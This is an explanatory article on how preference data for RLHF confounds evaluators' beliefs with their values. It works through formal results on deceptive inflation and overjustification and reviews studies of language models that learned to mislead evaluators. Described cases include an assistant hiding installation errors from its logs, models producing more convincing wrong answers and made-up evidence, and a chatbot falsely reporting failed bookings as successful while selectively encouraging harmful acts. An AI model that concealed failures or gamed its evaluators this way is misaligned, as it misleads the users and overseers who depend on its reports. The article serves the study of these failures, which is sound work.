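# Separating evaluators' beliefs about consequences from their values in AI preference data

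## How beliefs and values combine in a choice between two AI responses

Preference data record which of two AI responses, or two stretches of AI behaviour, someone chose. Companies that build AI systems collect them in bulk because many of the qualities they want, such as tact, clarity and usefulness, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as rules. The person who makes the choice is called the evaluator, though sometimes an AI model does this job instead. Training then makes the system more likely to give the kind of response that evaluators chose.

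An evaluator's choice between two responses depends on both their values and their beliefs. Their values are how good or bad an outcome is for them, whatever its probability. Their beliefs are what they take to be true about what the AI did or what will follow from it. Someone who picks the worse of two medical answers may want exactly what a good doctor wants but be wrong about which treatment works. The data records only the choice, so if developers treat it as a pure expression of values, the system can learn the evaluator's mistake as though it were what the evaluator wanted.

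The distinction between beliefs and values is old. The *Port-Royal Logic*, a 1662 French textbook, advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with the probability that it happens. In an essay published posthumously in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey assigned numbers to belief and preference together. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert traces the field's idea of a "preference" back through both works.

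### From comparisons to a trained system

The best-known way to shape an AI system's behaviour with evaluators' choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes its simplest form in four steps. First, evaluators rank outputs. Second, where several people have judged the same output, developers combine the judgments, for instance by majority rule. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any response. Fourth, they adjust the AI system by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score, so that it produces high-scoring responses more often.

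The reward model is needed because people are too slow to judge everything the AI system does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest, so evaluators' mistakes about the clips they saw could carry over to behaviour that nobody had looked at.

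To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert the gap between two players' ratings into the odds of a win. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction.

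Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the evaluator chose. The penalty is 0.26 if the model gave that response a probability of 77%, and 1.47 if it gave 23%. With enough comparisons of the same pair, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted probability of A matches the share of evaluators who chose A. If 77% chose A, the fitted scores are 1.2 apart, regardless of why those evaluators chose it.

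In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) classes RLHF as one type of preference fine-tuning, alongside methods that skip the reward model and train the AI system directly on the preference data. Those methods start from the same choices, so they inherit the same ambiguity about what a choice means.

### Where beliefs enter

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves open what the score is a score *of*. For an evaluator who sees everything and foresees everything, it can simply be the value of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what changes when the evaluator sees only part of it. They start from the return, the total value to the evaluator of a trajectory, which is a full sequence of states and actions. An evaluator who has only a partial view can't compare returns. What they can compare is the average return over all the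 trajectories they consider possible, each weighted by how probable they think it is. Lang and colleagues keep the logistic function and put this expected return in place of the actual one:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β × (believed expected return of A − believed expected return of B))

The number β measures how strongly the difference affects the evaluator's choice. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the response that looks better to them. The examples below use β = 1.

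With only one outcome at stake, the formula becomes very short. Say the outcome is worth v to the evaluator if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of response A is then the believed probability of the outcome after A, times v, and likewise for B. Subtract one from the other:

difference = (believed probability after A − believed probability after B) × v

In a hypothetical example, a town is deciding whether to approve a new road, and an AI drafts two leaflets about it. An evaluator who supports the road values approval at +2 and believes the probability of approval would be 0.8 with leaflet A and 0.2 with leaflet B. The difference in expected value is (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the supporter chooses A about 77% of the time.

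Now suppose the supporter has the two probabilities reversed. Leaflet A appeals to people who already like the road but irritates everyone else, so the true probabilities are 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B. A correctly informed supporter with the same value of +2 would face a difference of −1.2 and choose A about 23% of the time. The false belief alone changes the probability of choosing A by 54 percentage points and reverses which leaflet looks better in the data.

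Because belief and value multiply, choices can also fail to reflect a value. A supporter who thinks both leaflets are equally effective picks at random, however badly they want the road. Choices depend only on the product of belief and value, so an opponent who expected leaflet A to defeat the road would choose A just as often as the mistaken supporter does.

Real responses have more than one consequence, and the contributions of each add up. If the supporter also dislikes quarrels between neighbours (value −1) and thinks leaflet A is more likely to start one (probability 0.5, versus 0.1 for the other leaflet), this contributes −0.4, which lowers the total to 0.8 and the chance of choosing A to 69%.

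People don't do this arithmetic in their heads. Lang and colleagues say that their assumption about how people choose is false in practice, but defend it as optimistic because real evaluators should cause problems at least as bad. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, doubt that people hold probabilities over whole sequences of events. They instead describe a belief as a list of feature strengths, meaning how strongly the evaluator thinks each relevant property is present, and multiply each strength by how much the evaluator likes that property. The two versions require a researcher to write down quite different things, but both multiply beliefs by values.

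Another reason to keep the factors apart is that evaluators may be entitled to settle one but not the other. Coyne distinguishes using people's judgments as evidence from using them as authority. As evidence about a fact, a judgment is only as good as the person's knowledge of that fact. But a representative group can have the authority to settle a question because of who its members are, whether or not they are right. A single comparison between leaflets can mix the two uses. The townspeople arguably have a say over whether the road is desirable, but they have no comparable say over whether leaflet A would persuade anyone, which is a factual question they may be well or badly informed about.

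### What the beliefs are about

An evaluator can be wrong about what the AI did, what its response will cause, or how the trained system will behave later.

The classic case of evaluators mistaking what an AI did comes from early work on RLHF, described by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Evaluators watched video of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Lang and Forré use this case to show how such feedback could be interpreted better. The evaluators approved because they believed the hand had closed on the object, so their approval is good evidence that they valued grasping, and no evidence that they valued a hand hovering in front of the object. Standard training nevertheless credits the approval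 to the hovering, because that is what the robot actually did. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which changed the evaluators' beliefs but not their values.

Language models can do many more things that users don't see. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software by typing commands, and it can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them. A user who sees no errors has to guess whether the installation worked or the assistant hid the failure. If users assume it worked, hiding errors earns a better score than showing them, which gives the assistant an incentive to mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems more convincing but not more often correct.

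The leaflet example is different because the supporter can read every word of both leaflets. The mistake is about what the response will do in the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a clearer example. Two evaluators both want a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and they compare the same two short paths, one of which heads left, away from the treasure. An evaluator who thinks the left edge is a dead end will reject that path, while one who thinks the robot will reappear on the right will prefer it.

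The remaining kind of belief is easier to overlook because it concerns what the model will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with two routes to its destination, a short one along a cliff edge and a long one well away from it. An evaluator sees a clip of the car driving the cliff road perfectly. Whether the evaluator should prefer that clip depends on whether the trained car will be able to do the same. If the trained car will be slightly clumsy, rewarding the cliff road will lead it to drive off the cliff.

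Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real choices. Before comparing clips of a simulated self-driving car, some participants watched a video of it driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Participants then chose between a faster and a more cautious clip of the same route, both showing legal driving. In the final sample of 138 people, those who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about a system's abilities can shift preferences, but it gives only a weak indication of how much they do so in ordinary data collection.

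### Random errors and shared errors

Developers usually deal with evaluators' mistakes by collecting more labels, which works for some mistakes. If 100 correctly informed supporters compare the leaflets, on average 23% will choose A, but chance typically moves the result about four percentage points either way. With 10,000 supporters, that variation falls to about 0.4 points.

Careless answers do little harm either. Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators respond at random 10% of the time, which would move the supporters' 23% to 26%, still well on the correct side of 50%. A model that allows for the random answers can undo the shift. Reward models tolerate far more randomness. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better response higher. With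 half the labels randomised it still scored 0.757, and it dropped to 0.532, about the level of guessing, only when all of them were random.

Even false beliefs mostly cancel out when they err in opposite directions. If leaflet B's true advantage is 0.6, but half the supporters put it at 0.9 and half at 0.3, the first group chooses A about 14% of the time and the second about 35%. Together they choose A 25% of the time, close to the 23% rate among supporters who know the true advantage.

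Collecting more labels does not correct errors that point the same way. If all 10,000 supporters hold the original false belief, perhaps because they read the same bad forecast in the local paper, 77% choose A. The large sample makes that figure precise to within about half a point, but it is still the wrong number. Similarly, a thousand more evaluators watching the robot hand from the same camera angle would have seen the same apparent grasp.

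An error can shift the fitted scores even if only some evaluators share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the arithmetic for evaluators whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions, and the same arithmetic applies to a false belief. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people whose chance of choosing A has shifted by δ, the overall share moves by f × δ, however many labels there are. With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the fitted scores move apart by 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper presents the stress effect as a hypothesis to test. A shift of that size is tiny for one pair, but across a whole class of prompts it gives one style of response a steady advantage. In the leaflet example, if a fifth of the supporters hold the false belief and the rest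 are right, 34% choose A. The better leaflet still scores higher, but its lead in the reward model drops from 1.2 to about 0.67.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise separately from the tendency to prefer a fluent wrong answer. To counter that tendency, it recommends fact-checking, expert labels and answers tied to retrieved sources, all of which bring in better information.

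Citations are one of the better ways to study how common shared errors are in real preference data, because someone can check afterwards whether a source supports the claim attached to it. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from members of the public comparing answers by AI systems that search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to classify citations as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting, then added the counts to a Bradley-Terry model. Supporting citations raised a response's score (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant ones raised it almost as much (0.27).

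Many users probably took a link as a sign of support and didn't open it. The analysis is correlational, so it can't rule out that responses with irrelevant citations also have other features people like. But random voting can't explain the pattern, because it would favour neither response.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered the chance that they would choose a response by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. The comparisons came from a platform whose users clearly favoured relevant, correctly attributed citations, as its creators had already reported in *SciArena* (2025). These researchers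 differed from the first group in expertise and in the questions they asked, as well as in what they could check, so access to the sources may not fully explain the difference. Still, the preference for citations of any kind seems to depend on the evaluators and the setting, and a developer who drew every label from the first group could not have seen this from the votes alone.

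## How training rewards a model for exploiting evaluators' mistakes

Evaluators' shared mistakes do more damage once an AI system is trained on the evaluators' scores. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that scores highest, so if evaluators score some kind of bad behaviour too generously, the system can learn it. Lang and colleagues worked out when this happens with evaluators who see only part of what the AI did, and what behaviour results.

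### What the reward model learns

In this model, the AI system sees its whole situation, but the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file, and chooses based on the expected return under their belief about what happened. That belief can be any probability distribution over trajectories, even an unreasonable one.

Standard RLHF has no place for this belief. It treats the choice as a verdict on the two trajectories that really took place, so it gives each real trajectory whatever score best explains the choices. That score is the observed return:

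G_obs(t) = sum over all trajectories t′ of B(t′ | observation of t) × G(t′)

G is the return, and B is the probability the evaluator assigns to t′ after seeing the observation t produced. G_obs(t) is therefore the return t appears to have, which can differ from its actual return, G(t). When the robot hand only appeared to grasp its object, G was low but G_obs was high.

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns scores that equal the observed return G_obs, apart from a constant added to all of them. The evaluator chooses trajectory A over trajectory B with probability σ(β × (G_obs(A) − G_obs(B))). The reward model assumes that this probability is σ(β × (score of A − score of B)). Since the logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, the two formulas agree on every pair only if the gaps between scores equal the gaps between observed returns.

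This argument assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same trajectory always produces the same observation. If a camera sometimes fails, the evaluator's choice probabilities are averages over several logistic curves, and the scores can't be derived from them as simply. The argument also assumes a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores over whole trajectories.

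### Two ways to look better than the best policy

A policy is an AI system's rule for choosing actions. J is a policy's average return, and J_obs is its average observed return. The evaluator wants a high J, but training raises J_obs.

Lang and colleagues split the difference between the two into two kinds of error. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero:

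E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A trajectory with a return of 3 that looks like a 5 has an overestimation error of 2 and an underestimation error of 0. At least one of the errors is always zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ is simply G_obs − G. Averaging over everything a policy does gives:

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The definitions of the two failures compare a policy with a reference policy, for which Lang and colleagues use one that is truly optimal:

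- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

Overjustification is the less familiar of the two. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest for planning. If they spend the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser understands it more accurately, but the meeting is less useful. Giving an evaluator better information is normally good, and it counts as overjustification only when it leaves them worse off overall.

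The comparison with a reference is necessary because misjudgement alone doesn't show that a policy is bad. The paper's appendix gives examples of optimal policies that evaluators overrate and poor policies that they underrate.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations. If the truly optimal policy maximises J but not J_obs, and the policy that RLHF favours maximises J_obs but not J, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the optimal one.

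The proof starts from the fact that the favoured policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the favoured policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal one. More overestimation together with the better appearance is deceptive inflation, while less underestimation together with the lower return is overjustification.

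Both conditions on the policies matter. If a truly optimal policy also looks best to evaluators, RLHF may learn it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result quantitatively. They call J_obs − J the evaluation error, and show that the favoured policy's evaluation error must exceed the optimal policy's by at least as much as the evaluator loses in true return. If the favoured policy's true return is 10 lower than the optimal policy's, its evaluation error must be at least 10 higher. It follows that if the evaluation errors of any two policies never differ by more than 2, optimising for appearance can't lower the evaluator's true return by more than 2.

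The proof doesn't require training to reach a perfect optimum, which real training never does. It uses a lemma that applies to any two policies where the worse one looks better. The same dichotomy therefore applies to any stretch of training in which the scores go up while the true return goes down. The theorem doesn't show how often that happens.

Training without a reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), doesn't help. A system trained with DPO still behaves as though it were maximising some reward. According to a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh (2023) for a more general method, which Lang and colleagues cite, this implicit reward is the one that best matches the evaluators' choices. If the evaluators based their choices on partial observations, the best match is again the observed return.

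### Hidden error messages

The paper assigns numerical values to the outcomes in the case of the software assistant that can hide its errors from an evaluator who reads only the log. The assistant first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, which is worth 1 to the evaluator. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the chip. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5.

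The assistant can also add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command to discard any error messages. The log then shows successes but not failures. A hidden failure reduces the evaluator's utility by 5 + r, where r is how much they mind the hiding itself.

An evaluator who sees a log that mentions only the drivers can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Let h be the probability they give to a hidden failure, and p the chance that the CUDA installation works. With p = 0.5, h = 0.5 and r = 1, the options compare as follows:

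| After installing the drivers | Average return (J) | Average observed return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The last row shows how the error arises. Half the time the installation works and the total return is 11. Otherwise the return is 1 − 6 = −5, but the evaluator sees a log that is equally consistent with a harmless stop worth 1, and scores it as the average of the two, −2. The average observed return is therefore 4.5, although the true average is 3.

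RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors because hiding them looks best to the evaluator, even though showing them is actually best for the evaluator. The evaluator loses 0.5 but believes they have gained 1, so the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. This increase makes the behavior deceptive inflation.

How suspicious would the evaluator have to be to prevent this? The two ways of trying CUDA differ only when the installation fails. Compared with stopping after the drivers, a visible failure looks like a loss of 5, while a silent log looks like a loss of h × (5 + r). Hiding looks better whenever the second number is smaller, that is, whenever:

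h < 5 / (5 + r)

When r = 1, the evaluator minds hidden failures only slightly more than visible ones, and training favours showing errors only if the evaluator is at least 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. When r = 5, this threshold falls to 50%. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success.

More suspicion can also make the outcome worse. Trying to install CUDA is worthwhile only if its chance of success, p, is above one third. Suppose p is 10%, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. An evaluator with h = 0.9 is well above the threshold, so trying CUDA and showing errors scores higher (−2.5) than trying it and hiding them (about −2.9). But stopping also produces a silent log, which this evaluator scores at −4.4. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to show the errors, because an error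 message proves that it isn't hiding anything. The evaluator ends up 3.5 worse off than under the best policy. Average underestimation error falls from 5.4 under the best policy to 0 under the learned one, so this is overjustification.

No value of h would make this assistant stop. Trying CUDA with errors hidden leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so its expected score is higher by p × (10 + h × (5 + r)). As long as there is any chance of success, RLHF will reward trying more than stopping, even if a hidden failure would be a catastrophe.

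### Needlessly verbose logs

In the paper's other example, the log leaves out successes instead of failures. The assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, NumPy's installation produces a message only if it fails. With a "verbose" option, the log also shows success, along with a lot of output that the evaluator would rather not read.

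Leaving aside the value of Python, which is the same in every case, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r, and a failure −1. An evaluator who sees a log that mentions only Python gives probability d to a quiet success, and otherwise assumes that the assistant skipped NumPy. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, quiet installation is clearly best:

| After installing Python | Average return (J) | J_obs if d = 0.1 | J_obs if d = 0.9 |
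|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distrustful evaluator (d = 0.1) gets verbose logs, which carry an average penalty of 0.5 and only prove that the work took place. The trusting evaluator (d = 0.9) gets no NumPy, because the assistant receives most of the credit for a quiet success without risking a visible failure.

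Stopping looks as good as the evaluator's trust makes it, 5d. Verbose installation looks like p × (5 − r) − (1 − p), which simplifies to p × (6 − r) − 1. The learned behaviour therefore switches from verbose logs to skipping the work when:

d > (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 0.3 here. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, RLHF learned the right behaviour on one side of the threshold. In this example it is wrong on both sides. Quiet installation produces the same silent log as stopping when it works and an error when it fails, so stopping always looks better, whatever the evaluator believes.

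The trusting evaluator's case also meets both definitions. Overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5, and underestimation falls from 0.25 to 0 because the assistant no longer does any quiet work for the evaluator to undervalue. "Overjustification" is a slightly odd name for this, since the assistant has justified nothing, but the definitions describe how the errors change and don't always match the everyday sense of the words.

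Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training on the choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator. The CUDA results switched exactly where the formula predicted, but the NumPy results didn't match it in four settings, where the assistant learned verbose logging instead of skipping the work. These simulations check the algebra, but they can't show how well the model describes people because the simulated evaluator followed the model's assumptions by design.

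Evaluators can't, in general, avoid the problem by answering strategically instead of reporting what looks best to them. In another of the paper's examples, no ranking the evaluator gives will make training favour the good action. A good outcome and a bad one look identical to the evaluator, who can recognise a third outcome. One action always leads to the bad outcome. Another leads to the good outcome but has a small chance of ending in the third, and a last action always leads to the third. If the evaluator ranks the shared appearance above the third outcome, training favours the first action, because it guarantees that appearance. If the evaluator ranks it below, training favours the last action.

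### Why no intention is needed

These calculations don't depend on what the AI system knows or wants. Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. Lang and colleagues build on this definition and express the pursuit purely as a higher J_obs.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, told Daniel Filan (2024), in *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that the definition deliberately leaves out the system's internal reasoning so that trial and error is enough to meet it. An assistant that tries out commands at random will sometimes discard its error messages. Those attempts get better feedback, so training makes them more common, even if the assistant has no concept of an evaluator and no plan to mislead one.

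Whether a policy is deceptive in this sense therefore depends partly on how badly the evaluator reasons. Emmons imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door, and an owner who somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Few people would blame the robot. But if opening the door reliably earned approval, RLHF would teach the robot to keep doing it, and "deceptive" would then seem more apt. Someone who reserves "deception" for deliberate acts can still accept the theorem, because the false belief and the lost return are the same either way.

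RLHF can even reward a system for hiding bad luck. In one of the paper's examples, a system sometimes starts in a bad state by chance. It can then move to a rewarding state that would reveal the bad start, or to a less rewarding one that leaves the evaluator unsure. If the bad start is bad enough, RLHF favours the less rewarding state because it keeps the start hidden.

### When the incentive disappears

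If evaluators always knew how good each trajectory was, the observed return would equal the return and the model would have no mistakes to exploit. The incentive to exploit mistakes can also disappear when evaluators see very little. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and who updates on observations by the rules of probability.

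Such an evaluator judges each observation to be exactly as good as the average of the trajectories that lead to it under that policy. Individual trajectories may still look better or worse than they are, but these errors cancel out across the policy. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, an evaluator who knows that the assistant always tries CUDA with errors hidden knows that every silent log means a failure. For that policy, h is 1 and the average observed return drops from 4.5 to its true value of 3, so showing errors scores higher, at 3.5.

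Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. The evaluator's belief has to be right for every policy under consideration, not only for the behaviour in the training data. Suppose that during data collection the assistant stops after the drivers half the time, and otherwise tries CUDA with errors hidden. Out of four typical runs, two are stops, one is a hidden failure and one is a success. A well-informed evaluator would correctly believe that one in three silent logs conceals a failure. But one third is below the 0.83 threshold, so RLHF shifts the assistant towards hiding errors every time. The same belief is then badly wrong for the trained assistant, although each silent log looks the same as before.

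Filan and Emmons discussed this as a problem of equilibrium. Evaluators who expect deception get a system that spends its effort proving its honesty, and evaluators who don't expect it may get a deceptive one. Emmons was fairly relaxed about overjustification, which he described as a tax on being cautious. That seems reasonable when overjustification means a long log, but in the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success it means a failed installation, which harms the evaluator more than working drivers would help.

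### Evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it

Many people who judge language models can read the whole response but may still misjudge it, like someone who checks a long mathematical proof without the training to spot its flaw. Lang and Forré extend the observed return to this case by letting the evaluator observe the complete trajectory but have mistaken beliefs about the strengths of its features. Suppose correctness is worth 10, and an evaluator believes a proof's correctness is 0.9 when it is really 0. The proof's return is 0, but its observed return is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

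The proof of Theorem 4.5 also works here, because it uses only the difference between how good a behaviour looks and how good it is, whatever causes that difference. Emmons told Filan that the trade-off probably affects any process that maximises people's belief about how good things are, though he wanted to check the mathematics. The lemma behind the theorem supports his view, since it refers to neither RLHF nor partial observation.

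Emmons also said that limited human reasoning was part of the motivation for the original model. If two chess players look at the same board but one can examine ten times as many continuations, that player in effect sees facts about the position that the other doesn't. The comparison is suggestive, but he acknowledged that the paper contains nothing precise about limits on reasoning.

The step from choices to scores applies less exactly here. An evaluator may catch a flaw in a proof one day and miss it the next, so the same response doesn't always produce the same belief. As with the unreliable camera, the scores no longer exactly equal the average observed return. The incentive probably keeps the same direction, since flaws that evaluators often miss still lower the score less than flaws they always catch, but the exact thresholds no longer hold.

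With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model learns all of its evaluators' consistent misunderstandings, but in practice some are much easier to learn than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some of the weaker model's errors but not all of them. Systematic errors are the most likely to be learned, particularly where a simple rule predicts much of the feedback. The paper's main example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A reward model could fit many approving judgments with a crude rule such as "agree with the user", whereas predicting which subtle flaws a tired evaluator will overlook is much harder. The theorem may therefore overstate the problem for idiosyncratic mistakes, but not for simple, widely shared ones. Lang and Forré also cite experiments in which trained language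 models misled evaluators who were short of time or expertise.

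## Evidence that language models learn to exploit mistaken approval

If evaluators approve of a model more often after training, the model may simply have improved. To show that it has learned to exploit their mistakes, researchers must also measure whether its answers are correct, or whether people are better off for following them. Even a gap between approval and correctness doesn't show that evaluators were mistaken, because people may like an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as the reassurance it gives. Lang and colleagues showed that training can reward models for exploiting false beliefs. The evidence on how often this happens in practice is more mixed than the best-known early results suggest.

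### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models and had people check their work before and after training. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. Readers with no time limit had already established the right answers to the questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

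The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check the answers and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience checked the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two AI systems' answers, and a task-specific one on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

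Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose and evaluators made more mistakes:

| Setup | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

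These evaluators were wrong about facts. They had to state how confident they were that an output was correct, and they earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a question if they were right, so they had no reason to approve an answer just because they liked it. With the task-specific reward model, they did worse than chance.

The trained models were better at appearing correct. Both the original and the trained question-answering models made up evidence, but the trained model made up more plausible evidence and was less likely to contradict itself. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied more on running tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators even spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540).

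Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the question-answering passages so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all during this training. A model trained this way can do little to become more accurate, but it can still learn to sound more convincing. The programming setup had a milder version of this flaw. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable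 code.

The critics then repeated the training for the question-answering setup with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Training on this reward, which was learned from human preferences, raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

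They didn't repeat the human study, so the remaining wrong answers may still have become harder to catch. Even then, evaluators could be misled less often overall, because fewer answers would be wrong. If evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study, the rise in accuracy from 49% to 72% would still reduce the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved from about 24% to 20%.

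The critics also tried the newer model with the passages cut and hidden again. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so they concluded that the model was no longer gaming its reward. But Wen and colleagues had looked for approval rising faster than correctness, and that arguably still happened, because the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that truncation is common in training software, and that they withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to read them. This is a reasonable way to imitate hurried reviewers, but a developer who wanted correct answers would normally give the reward model the passage. The human study still shows that training can make wrong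 answers more convincing to people who are trying hard to judge them correctly, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

### Simulated users

Chandna and colleagues were sceptical about training on paid evaluators' judgments, but they accepted that training on user feedback had already produced misleading behaviour in real products. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped run an earlier experiment on training with user feedback.

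In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users, until satisfaction stopped rising. They measured harmful behaviour, mostly as judged by another AI model, rather than correctness or evaluators' error rates. Harmful behaviour increased in all four scenarios, although the chatbot had already been through safety training.

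In one scenario, the chatbot clearly exploits a false belief. A user asks it to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user doesn't see the error. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A user who is happy because they think the ticket was booked is mistaken about what the chatbot did, like the user whose software assistant hides its error messages.

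The other scenarios are harder to interpret. In one, users say they badly want to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and give good ratings to a chatbot that encourages them. A real person might give such a rating because they wrongly expect the act to turn out well, or because they want encouragement whatever the outcome. The simulated ratings would be the same either way. In another scenario, the chatbot learns to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme, and users may simply like being agreed with.

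Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details about their character, gave them that encouragement, and behaved normally with everyone else. Paid evaluators are usually anonymous to the model, so it can't single them out in the same way.

Williams and colleagues also tested some remedies. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When a second AI model was used to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the problem.

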